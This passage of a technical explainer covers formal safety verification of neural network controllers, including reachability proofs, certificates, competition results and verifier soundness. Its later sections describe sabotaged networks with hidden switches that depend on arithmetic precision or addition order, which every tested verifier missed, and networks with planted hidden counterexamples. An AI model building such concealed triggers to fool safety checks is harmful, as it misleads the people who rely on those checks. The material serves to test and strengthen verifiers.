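They also applied the method to neural networks for a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The system has one network for each previous piece of advice, and each network has 270 ReLUs. An accident means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program proved two of eight networks safe, assuming that the other aircraft flies level and leaving aside the advice "clear of conflict". For one of the two, the straight-line approximation had produced false counterexamples, so the proof needed the check against the exact curves.

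The other six networks were unsafe. The program found the first counterexample in each within about an hour and a half and then listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples per network. In one counterexample, the network's advice to the pilot switched from climbing to descending, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. In a separate test, Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but their program proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

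This method can also raise false alarms. It counts a forbidden action as a failure even in a state that the closed loop never reaches from the initial set. The envelope may also be stricter than necessary, so a controller could violate it and still avoid an accident. The braking boundary for cruise control is exact, so crossing it makes a collision certain. For other systems, a violation is evidence of danger only when someone shows that it leads to an accident, as Teuber and colleagues did for the aircraft.

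### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

If no envelope is available, a developer can train a second neural network to describe the invariant set. This network computes a number V(x) for each state x, and a threshold on V separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. A function used this way to prove safety is called a barrier function. For cruise control, v²/200 − p would work while the cars are getting closer, because it is negative exactly when the car can still stop in time.

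A Lyapunov function is a related tool for proving that a system eventually reaches a goal. Its value falls at every step, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction until it hangs still. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combined both ideas in one function with three conditions:

V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x

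V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x, where α is larger than β

V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, where x′ is the next state and ε is a positive number

V is at most β at the start of every trajectory and falls until the trajectory reaches the goal. It therefore never reaches α, the threshold at which unsafe states begin. If V also has a lowest possible value, it cannot fall forever, so the trajectory must reach the goal.

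The proof sets no useful deadline for arrival. Mandal and colleagues used β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, so if the lowest value of V were −10, the conditions would allow a trajectory 110 million steps to arrive. The conditions also apply only to the readings, not to the motion between them.

Mandal and colleagues tested the method on the docking spacecraft. Even short approaches took about 50 steps on average, and checking them directly would have required a verifier to analyse 50 linked copies of the controller. The certificate reduces this to one step. To find the certificate, they trained it together with the controller and passed both to a verifier. Whenever the verifier found a state that broke one of the conditions, they added nearby states to the training data and trained again.

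In its basic form, this procedure succeeded only once, for the smallest starting region, which reached 1 m from the docking point in each direction. Fixing the value of V in the goal and the unsafe set by hand, so that the network had to learn only the values in between, made it work for regions of up to 3 m. A chain of controllers, each with its own certificate, extended the method to larger regions. The outermost controller brings the spacecraft into the region that the next certificate covers, and this repeats until the spacecraft reaches the docking point. Five such controllers covered a region of 11 m in 5.7 hours of training and verification, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage.

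### Which proof to use

The methods differ in what a developer has to supply and in what the finished proof covers.

| | Forward reachability | Control envelope | Trained certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Equations of motion | Equations of motion and a proved envelope | Equations of motion and a second network |
| What the verifier checks | Each step in turn, from the initial set | One step, from everywhere in the invariant set | One step, from every state with V(x) ≤ β |
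| What the proof covers | All motion up to the horizon, or for all time after a fixed point | All motion, for all time | All readings until the goal, and arrival at the goal |
| Common cause of failure | The computed set grows too large | The controller takes a forbidden action somewhere in the set | Training finds no valid certificate |

Researchers disagree about whether a finite-horizon proof is enough. Teuber and colleagues consider a guarantee measured in seconds insufficient for many systems that people would want to deploy. Wu and colleagues concede that a finite-horizon guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant set, but argue that it is a more practical target because invariant sets have proved extremely hard to find for all but the simplest systems.

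The better choice depends on the task. A drone that flies past a few obstacles is out of danger once it has passed them, so a finite horizon can cover the whole manoeuvre. A cruise control system has no end point like this, and its stopping distance is simple enough that an exact envelope can be calculated.

Proof and simulation can also be combined. Wu and colleagues proved one of their drones safe for 15 steps from every state in the initial set, then simulated 500-step episodes from 10 million sampled starting states and found no unsafe episodes. For the other 485 steps, the simulations give only a statistical bound of about 3 unsafe runs in 10 million, which holds for starting states drawn in the same way.

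### Training for provability

Two controllers can be equally safe in simulation but differ greatly in how hard they are to prove safe. If a controller's action changes sharply between neighbouring states, the verifier has to use wide bounds, and the sets it computes grow quickly. Developers can avoid this by using the verifier's results when they train the controller.

Wu and colleagues did so in 2024. Their method starts with a controller from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and adds a penalty whenever the verifier's computed set overlaps the unsafe set. Suppose an obstacle occupies the positions from a to b, and the verifier calculates that the vehicle's position will lie between l and u. The penalty is then

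max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

With an obstacle from 2 to 3 m and a computed range from 1 to 2.4 m, the penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. It drops to zero once the upper end of the range falls to 2 m. Even if no real trajectory ever hit the obstacle, training can lower the penalty by making the controller steer the vehicle further away or by making the controller easier to bound.

The penalty would be useless at the start of training if it covered the full horizon, because the computed sets would be enormous. Wu and colleagues therefore use a curriculum, training the controller until the verifier can prove it safe for one step, then two, and so on. Learning to be safe at step 20 can undo what the controller learned for step 10, so the program stores the starting regions that came close to failing at earlier steps and keeps training on them. If the verifier still cannot prove some starting states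 safe at the end, the program trains separate controllers for them. At run time, the system looks up the controller proved safe for its starting state. The lane-following task needed one controller, and a drone flying past fixed obstacles needed four.

Long horizons also use a lot of memory, because a calculation over 50 steps contains 50 copies of the controller. Wu and colleagues split the horizon into shorter stretches and restart the calculation from the computed box at the end of each. Each restart discards the relations between the variables, as the crude verifier in the table did at every step. They argue that this loses little precision because training has already tightened the earlier boxes.

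In lane following, the verified controller was proved safe for 80 steps, compared with at most 8 for controllers trained by five other methods. Its average reward was lower, at 214 against 383 for the best of the others. In the remaining four tasks, the verified controllers earned about as much reward as the others.

Later work has followed the same approach. Kresse and colleagues count *Learning verifiable control policies using relaxed verification*, by Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), among the methods that add information about computed sets to the training objective. Shen and Chou penalise the size of the computed set rather than its overlap with particular obstacles, so a developer does not need to know the unsafe set during training. Their curriculum lengthens the horizon while shrinking the uncertainty about the starting state from a large value to the intended one. On 1,000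 random starting sets for a drone and for a robot that pushes an object, this made the computed sets much smaller and the performance only slightly worse.

The 2026 competition tested such training directly, using two controllers of the same size for a robot that must drive around an obstacle to a goal. One came from standard reinforcement learning, and the developers had trained the other on whole sets of states at once. CORA proved both safe, but it needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the other.

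A developer can also choose a type of controller that is easy to analyse. The cell-based controllers of Kresse and colleagues take only one action per cell, so a verifier never has to bound the network. Kresse and colleagues proved three such controllers safe for the docking task, two of them after repairs, from a larger starting region than the one for which CORA's answer was "unknown". The verifier still has to approximate the motion, and its computing time grows with the number of cells that the boxes pass through. Kresse and colleagues name systems with more state variables as the most important open challenge.

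## Read the verification counts

A verification count is any tally of what a verifier has settled, such as controllers certified or steps proved safe. To interpret one, readers need to know the total it is out of and how it treats claims that the verifier could neither prove nor refute.

| Count | Out of | Effect of an unknown answer or timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers certified | All controllers trained | The controller counts as not certified, although it may be safe |
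| Benchmark instances solved | All instances in the benchmark | The instance counts as unsolved |
| Properties proved | All pairs of a property and a network | The property counts as not proved |
| Share of the initial set certified | The number of regions, or their total volume | The region counts as not certified |
| Steps verified | The horizon that the task requires | A single unknown region can end the count |
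| Time taken | All problems attempted | Averages often leave the problem out |

A count of certified controllers depends on what happened before the verifier ran. Kresse and colleagues certified all three of their docking controllers, but two of them only after repairs. Their count is therefore three of three for training plus repair, but one of three for training alone.

Selecting the best of several controllers distorts verification results less than simulation results. If a developer trains ten controllers and publishes the only one a sound verifier could certify, the proof is still valid. But to judge how reliably the training method works, readers need to know that the verifier could not certify the other nine.

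### Unknown answers and timeouts

A timeout is an unknown result caused by a time limit, and the limit may have little to do with the problem. The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, allows six hours for each benchmark. The benchmark for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has 186 instances, so each gets 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues note that verifying these instances originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

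There can be enough unknown answers to reverse a comparison. Ladner and colleagues give results for two image classifiers of different widths on 10,000 test images. For each image, a verifier had 1,000 seconds to prove that no tiny change would lead to a wrong classification. It succeeded for 66.0% of images with the narrower network and 60.3% with the wider one, and timed out on 6.6% and 14.3% respectively. If all these unknown claims were true, the wider network would be ahead, at 74.6% against 72.6%. The same can happen with controllers, so a report should list verified, violated and unknown claims separately.

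Average running times can mislead for the same reason. Suppose one tool solves nine of ten problems in 1 second each and times out on the last after 116 seconds. Another tool also solves those nine in 1 second each, then solves the last in 100 seconds. The first tool averages 1 second over the problems it solved and the second averages 10.9 seconds, although the second solved one more problem. Counting the timeout as 116 seconds raises the first tool's average to 12.5 seconds.

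### Proofs and counterexamples in one total

In VNN-COMP, an instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for either proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. The competition's table of "instances verified" counts both results. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, has 3,164 instances in this table, of which 1,982 are proofs and 1,182 (37%) are counterexamples showing that the network violates the property.

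Adding proofs and counterexamples together makes sense for comparing tools, since both are correct answers. But the total does not measure how many properties hold, and the tool with the higher total may have proved fewer of them. The tool n2v solved 1,677 instances and ACT solved 1,558, but ACT produced 799 proofs and n2v only 632.

The total also gives more weight to benchmarks with many instances, so one with 1,080 instances can count 18 times as much as one with 60. The official score avoids this by giving the best tool on each benchmark 100 points, whatever the number of instances. Bright solved 2,048 instances across 11 benchmarks, slightly more than the 1,991 NNV solved across 19, but NNV has the higher score.

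The share solved also depends on how the instances were chosen. For the benchmark with 60 instances, the proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on a large pool of properties, then drew 30% of the instances from those the verifier had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. A low success rate on this benchmark is therefore partly a result of its design.

### Regions and volume

The number of regions proved safe depends on how finely the verifier splits the initial set. Suppose it divides the set into ten equal boxes and proves nine of them safe, or 90%. It then splits the remaining box into 100 equal pieces and proves 50 of those safe. It has now proved 59 of 109 regions safe, or 54%, but the certified share of the volume has risen from 90% to 95%.

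Different tools also split the same problem differently. In one instance from the 2026 competition for closed-loop verifiers (ARCH-COMP), a cart on a spring has to stay within fixed limits for 20 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that, to prove the same claim, CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 12 pieces and JuliaReach divided it into 240.

The certified share of the volume does not depend on how the set of starting states is split, but it shrinks quickly as the number of variables grows. A proof that covers half the range of each variable covers a quarter of the volume with two variables and 1/4,096 with twelve. The share can be read as a probability only if starting states are spread evenly over the set. A developer who reports a certified share should therefore also give the certified range of each variable.

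### Results of the 2026 closed-loop competition

Four tools took part in ARCH-COMP 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances, because some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions. A dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Benchmark (instances) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (1) | verified | verified | verified | verified |
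| Cart on a spring (3) | 3 verified | 3 verified | 3 verified | 2 verified |
| Unicycle (1) | verified | verified | verified | – |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (8) | 3 verified, 5 violated | 3 verified, 5 violated | 2 verified, 2 violated | – |
| Single pendulum (1) | verified | verified | verified | violated |
| Double pendulum (2) | 1 violated, 1 unknown | 1 verified, 1 violated | 1 verified, 1 violated | – |
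| Airplane (1) | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Attitude control (1) | verified | verified | verified | unclear |
| Quadrotor drone (1) | verified | verified | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking (1) | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation (2) | 2 verified | 2 verified | 1 verified, 1 unknown | 1 verified |
| Cart and pole (1) | verified for a smaller initial set | unknown | – | – |

No tool certified the full docking region. JuliaReach found a proof only after halving the range of both starting velocities, which leaves a quarter of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which is nonlinear in the spacecraft's position and velocity. (The docking proofs of Kresse and colleagues are for different controllers.)

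The competition reports proofs for smaller initial sets inconsistently. CORA's proof for the cart and pole covers 40% of the range of each of four variables, or 2.6% of the volume, and its results table marks the instance as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach's proof for a quarter of the docking region is listed as unknown, as is its proof for the drone, which covers 1% of the range of each of six variables, or one trillionth of the volume.

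A results table can also omit failed attempts. JuliaReach could not verify one of the two navigation controllers, but its table leaves that instance out instead of marking it as unknown. A success rate calculated from the listed instances would be too high.

A verification result can depend on an assumption made in the instance, as the aircraft benchmark shows. The specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to the system's advice. CORA and CROWN-Reach instead tested two fixed rules. In the first, the pilot always picks the middle of the allowed range, and in the second, the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, both tools verified safety under the first rule and found a violation under the second. The first result does not prove the system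 safe, because the second shows that permitted accelerations can lead to a near-collision. JuliaReach tested only the first rule.

Six of CORA's 14 verified instances require the system to reach or hold a target rather than avoid an unsafe set. For example, a drone must settle at the right altitude. Proofs for these six instances are useful, but they do not belong in a count of safety proofs.

The double pendulum results also don't show which of the two controllers is safer. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the one labelled "less robust" and found a violation for the one labelled "more robust". But the "more robust" controller had to keep every variable between −1.5 and 1.5, while the other was allowed anything from −1.7 to 2. CORA returned "unknown" for the "less robust" controller after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved it safe in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 825 seconds. CORA might also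 have proved it safe with more splitting.

The results from immrax are for controllers that react continuously, which explains why it found a violation for the single pendulum where the other tools found a proof. Its result for attitude control is unclear because the results table marks the instance as violated, but the text describes it as verified.

Comparisons between years need the same care, because verification counts and running times can change when the controllers have not. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the previous competition, in which five tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks. NNV did not return in 2026, and the other four tools' results stayed essentially the same. A total across all tools would therefore have fallen by the number of benchmarks NNV had solved, although no controller had become less safe. JuliaReach's running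 time for the cart that must stay within its limits fell from 232 to 66 seconds after its developers reworked the underlying software.

### Steps verified

How much time a given number of verified steps covers depends on how often the controller acts. In ARCH-COMP, the cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the docking controller acts once per second, so 40 steps last 0.8 seconds for the cart and pole and 40 seconds for docking.

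Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a well-documented early example of this count. They compared their method, which trains controllers for provability, with existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. The table shows the largest number of steps for which a verifier could prove the whole initial set safe. The last two columns show how often the same controllers stayed safe in 500-step simulations.

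| Task | Steps verified, new method | Steps verified, best other method | Safe in simulation, new method | Safe in simulation, that other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Car avoiding moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 100% | 89.5% |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 100% | 59.2% |

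A controller with a short verified horizon can still be safe. In lane following, the verified horizons differ by a factor of ten, but the simulation results differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. For the 3D drone, the controller with 4 verified steps stayed safe in 59.2% of cases, while another with 3 verified steps stayed safe in 88.3%.

Wu and colleagues also report the percentage of regions that the verifier could prove safe for the full target horizon. This percentage can be high even when the verifier can prove the whole initial set safe for only a few steps, because that step count ends as soon as one region fails. In lane following, under a controller trained with RESPO, the verifier proved 99.8% of regions safe for 80 steps but could prove the whole initial set safe for only 7.

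The two counts can rank controllers in opposite orders. For the 3D drone, the verifier proved 41.1% of regions safe for all 15 steps under a controller trained with MBPPO, but the whole set safe for only 1 step. Under a controller trained with CAP, it proved no regions safe for 15 steps, but the whole set safe for 4. The percentage of regions is more useful to a developer who can restrict where the drone starts, and the number of steps proved for the whole set is more useful to one who must allow every start.

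Wu and colleagues define the simulation percentages as the percentage of regions in the initial set that are "empirically safe" for a given number of steps, based on 10 million sampled starting states. In discussing the results, however, they describe the CAP drone as unsafe "over 40% of the time during an episode". By their definition, that figure is the share of starts or regions that lead to a violation at some point. The drone could spend a far smaller share of its time in the unsafe set.

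The definition also leaves open whether one unsafe sample makes a whole region unsafe. If it does, the percentage depends on the size of the regions and is not a rate of unsafe trajectories. Wu and colleagues truncate percentages instead of rounding them, so they report 100% only when they find no violations. If the unit is a single starting state, 99.9% can mean from one to 10,000 unsafe starts in 10 million.

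### Properties of the network and safety of the loop

A proof about a network alone covers a single decision. It shows that for a given set of inputs, the network outputs an action from a given set. To rule out accidents, a proof must also cover how the physical system responds and what the network does next.

ACAS Xu is the best-known case in which researchers proved properties of a system's neural networks but collisions remained possible. This collision avoidance system, part of the ACAS X family, issues one of five advisories each second: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The original design stored its decisions in a large table, and its developers proposed compressing the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. These networks became a standard test for verifiers. One of the standard properties requires the network to advise a turn when another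 aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, but it does not require the turn to be sharp enough to avoid a collision, or the network to keep advising it a second later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop by working backwards from near mid-air collisions. They defined these as states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. Their method has four steps:

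1. It divides the collision states into small sets.
2. For each set and each possible piece of advice, it computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps the ones in which they would really have given that advice.
4. It repeats the calculation from the states it kept. If none remain, the collision cannot happen. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, it has found a path from a valid starting state to a collision.

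Bak and Tran made the third step possible by rounding each state to a grid before passing it to a network, so they only had to run the networks on a finite number of inputs. Because a path found this way could be an effect of the rounding, they made the grid finer until they found collisions in the original system, without rounding.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every piece of advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Sensor errors, slow responses or evasive manoeuvres therefore cannot explain the collisions. They were able to prove the rounded system safe under tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft that carries it.

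Teuber and colleagues cite these collisions as a reason to verify closed loops, and they put "verified" in quotation marks when describing earlier work on the networks. The earlier proofs may still be correct, because a network can satisfy a property that is too weak to prevent a collision. The ACAS Xu benchmark in VNN-COMP still tests only the networks. Its 186 instances consist of four properties checked on all 45 networks and six more checked on one network each. A tool could settle all 186 without showing that the aircraft avoid each other.

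### Proofs for a random sample

If a verifier cannot handle the whole initial set, it may still be able to prove safety from individual starting states. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, turn such proofs into a statistical claim about all starts. They draw N starting states at random and ask a verifier to prove each one safe for K steps. If it succeeds for V of them, then with confidence 1 − δ,

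probability of a safe start ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

The square root term is a margin for chance variation in which starting states are sampled. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states, which gives a margin of 3.0 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the verifier proves all 2,000 safe, the bound is 97.0%, and if it proves 1,900, the bound is 92.0%. An unknown answer counts as a failure to verify, so it lowers the bound but keeps it valid. The share of unsafe starts can therefore be less than 8% when the bound is 92%.

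This formula is much looser than necessary when the verifier succeeds almost every time. With 2,000 successes out of 2,000, the exact binomial bound used for clean simulation runs gives 99.85% instead of 97.0%. A 99.9% guarantee requires about 1.8 million successful proofs and no failures with the formula, but about 3,000 with the exact bound. Reports should state V and N so that readers can calculate the tighter bound.

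Each proof covers many possible trajectories from the same start, which is its advantage over simulation. Ma and colleagues study controllers that steer from camera images, where the same position can look different depending on the light or the surroundings. A simulated run tests one sequence of images, whereas their verifier covers every image that a second neural network, the image generator, can produce. The generator takes the vehicle's state and ten other numbers and outputs an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image. Training is meant to make those ten numbers represent variation in lighting, road texture and surroundings.

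They tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, a simulated car and a one-tenth-scale model car. Their controllers had higher bounds than controllers from three other methods, including Wu and colleagues' 2024 method.

The bound applies to a real camera only if the generator can produce a close match for every image the camera might record. Ma and colleagues state this assumption but do not prove it. For the model car, they adapted a generator from the driving simulator using 400 labelled photographs, which is little evidence for a claim about every possible view.

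## Test whether the verifier is sound

A "verified" result implies that a controller has no unsafe trajectories only if the verifier is sound. If the verifier can return "verified" when the claim is false, a reported count of zero unsafe trajectories is unsupported. The developer's records cannot show whether the verifier is sound, because a correct proof and a programming error can produce the same log entry.

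Anyone can test a reported violation by running its counterexample, but only some verifiers can produce a proof that a separate program can check. Users therefore quickly notice counterexamples that don't work, but may not discover a false proof until the controller fails.

Suppose a developer submits 1,000 controllers, of which 100 have at least one unsafe trajectory within the scope of the claim. If the verifier passes 2% of the unsafe controllers and 70% of the safe ones, it certifies 2 + 630 = 632 controllers, and about 0.3% of those are unsafe. The table varies these assumptions.

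| Unsafe before verification | Unsafe controllers passed | Safe controllers passed | Unsafe among the verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 70% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Only a sound verifier guarantees that no certified controller is unsafe, whatever mix of safe and unsafe controllers it checks. If the verifier is unsound, the probability that a certified controller is safe also depends on how often the training method produces safe controllers.

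The calculation is optimistic in assuming that false proofs occur at random. A rate of 2% could also mean that the verifier is wrong about every controller with a certain kind of layer and right about all others. Training for provability may make the problem worse, because it rewards false proofs as much as true ones and so could steer a controller towards the verifier's errors.

Most of the evidence below comes from verifiers for single networks. It also matters for closed loops, because methods such as Teuber and colleagues' use a network verifier for part of the work and inherit its errors.

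### Programming errors and unsupported features

A verifier's code can contain a bug even if its mathematical design is correct. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one in auto_LiRPA, a software library that computes bounds on a network's output. The bug affected average pooling, in which a layer slides a window across its input and outputs the average of the values in each window. The library's code was correct only if the window moved by its own width each time. For networks where it moved by a different distance, the library computed wrong bounds without reporting an error.

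Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false proofs because of a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library they both use. A user who compared their results would have found that they agreed. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. They could have prevented the false proofs by making the program return "unknown" for any layer it did not fully support.

External software can also introduce errors into a verifier's results. In the 2023 neural network verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, but the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, though Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown.

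A verifier may also prove the wrong claim because it misreads the property. Until 2026, the competition's standard language for writing properties had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Ladner and colleagues note that every team had to write its own parser, and that the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. A new version of the language has a formal grammar. Users of older tools should check that the verifier parses the property as intended.

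Some tools report a property as verified without proving it. SobolBox samples a network's inputs and uses an optimiser to look for extreme outputs, then reports the property as verified if the range it finds contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and SobolBox's developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Two other tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. An answer from such a method belongs with the simulation results, along with its confidence level.

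### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of binary digits, and round whatever does not fit. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it down. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting 16,777,216 before adding 1 gives 1 in either format.

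Rounding can introduce errors into the verifier's own calculation. Bound propagation can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Verifiers that call an optimisation program are more vulnerable to these errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes an attack by Zombori and colleagues (2021), who built a network that triggers numerical errors in such a program. In a later test on eight verifier configurations, the attack succeeded against three, all of which use optimisation.

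A verifier with perfect arithmetic could still be wrong about the controller in the vehicle. Verifiers prove claims about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step. Jia and Rinard (2021) demonstrated a related attack that works when the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity extended this in *No Soundness in the Real World* by adding a hidden switch to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch is a unit that computes a sum like the one above, so its output depends on the computer's precision or the order of addition. One output makes the network give wrong answers, and the other has no effect.

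The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others. With one of the switches, the network failed when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor with the same software.

Szász and colleagues then gave the altered networks to ten verifier configurations. All ten missed the switch that detects precision. All ten also missed the hardest of three switches that detect the order of addition, while six missed the middle one and none missed the easiest. The hardest switch wasn't activated in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, but they argue that a sound verifier should still have allowed for it, since users can rarely list every order in which a complex system might add numbers.

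These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the results matter most to people who get a controller from a supplier they don't trust. In an ordinary controller, rounding errors are usually tiny. If rounding changed the cruise control action by 0.001 m/s², the gap at the next reading would change by 0.000005 m. A controller that picks the highest-scoring action is more sensitive, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores and change the action from "climb" to "descend".

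Developers can reduce the problem by fixing the precision and the order of operations in the deployed system. Szász and colleagues prove that simple bound propagation is then sound for the deployed network, provided the propagation uses the same order and rounding rules. Developers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, for which a verifier can bound the rounding error. For a controller with a continuous output, the verifier can widen the range of possible actions by such a bound at each step.

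### Networks with hidden counterexamples

A false proof is hard to catch when nobody knows the right answer, so Zhou and colleagues trained networks to make known mistakes. They chose random input points and, for half of them, trained the network to misclassify a second point nearby. They then asked verifiers to prove that the network classifies everything near each original point correctly. Whenever a verifier reports "verified" for a point with a known mistake nearby, its proof is false.

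The mistakes also had to be hard to find, because many verifiers search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, and if they find one, they never run the code under test. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the network to do two conflicting things. It had to misclassify the chosen point, but only by a small margin, since a large error would be easier to detect. It also had to resist repeated attacks, and the training used up to 300 recent attacks on each input. When they used only the latest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden.

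The researchers planted 260 counterexamples in 26 networks. After training, they ran much stronger attacks and discarded every counterexample the attacks found, which left 206. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary inputs without a planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every claim is false.

Three verifiers gave false proofs:

| Verifier | Affected networks | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
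| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10, or 7 of 10 with another splitting method |
| NeuralSAT | The same two | 10 of 10, or 4 of 10 with another splitting method |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Two vision transformers and one network with a smooth activation function | 29 of 30 |

The errors were concentrated in two networks. Over the whole benchmark, α,β-CROWN gave false proofs for at most 10 of 206 claims, or about 5%. But with its worse splitting method, it was wrong about every hidden counterexample in those two networks and none in the others. The average rate would therefore have been a poor estimate of the error rate for either kind of network.

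PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs. For some network types this is weak evidence of soundness, because a tool that never returns "verified" cannot fail the test. For example, neither tool could prove anything about the ordinary inputs of the networks with average pooling. Finding no false proofs is stronger evidence where the tool also proves a good share of the ordinary claims.

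Zhou and colleagues also measured how large a bug must be for the benchmark to reveal it. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to make them check too small a range of inputs and use bounds that were too narrow. The benchmark did not expose a false proof until these ranges had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When they instead made the tools skip subproblems at random, the tools had to skip at least 38% of them before the benchmark exposed a false proof.

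The planted counterexamples lie within 2% of the edge of the input range, so shrinking the range by slightly more than 2% is enough to exclude them. The altered tools probably still could not finish a proof because the remaining problem was too hard. The benchmark can therefore miss a bug that would produce false proofs on easier networks.

### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being correct. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same penalty for the previous year.

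A tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero, so further errors are not penalized once they would take the score below that. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct and 86 incorrect answers on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, for a total of −3,270 points. That total counted as zero, which kept NeuralSAT from placing third overall.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the property's limits to allow for rounding, so contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if a property requires an output above 0 and the lowest output the network can produce is 0.00005, the property holds. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that produces this output would pass as a counterexample.

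Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed software version and check the output with no tolerance. If the output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its 10 points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. A tool's count of violations can therefore include properties that hold. The check uses floating-point arithmetic, so the result in very close cases can depend on the software version.

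Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU, a set of networks with known answers |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on altered digit images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
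| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

This table counts both false proofs and answers of "violated" that came without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, which probably explains most of its 955 cases. SuperSimple's 14 cases and CORA's one all involve properties that are false by construction, so each was either a false proof or a correct answer with an invalid counterexample.

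The single incorrect result for α,β-CROWN was almost certainly a counterexample that failed the check, not a false proof. The organisers reject a proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, and no tool did so for that instance.

Under the same rule, the table can miss false proofs, because the organisers credit a claimed proof if no tool finds a counterexample. They credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, although its method cannot prove anything. On the image generators, they credited it with nine, one more than any other tool.

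A similar doubt applies to the 2026 results for vision transformers, where ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances and α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed the instances for which an attack found a counterexample. Marabou's unsound perfect result in 2023 was also on a vision transformer benchmark from the same team.

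### A verifier written by AI

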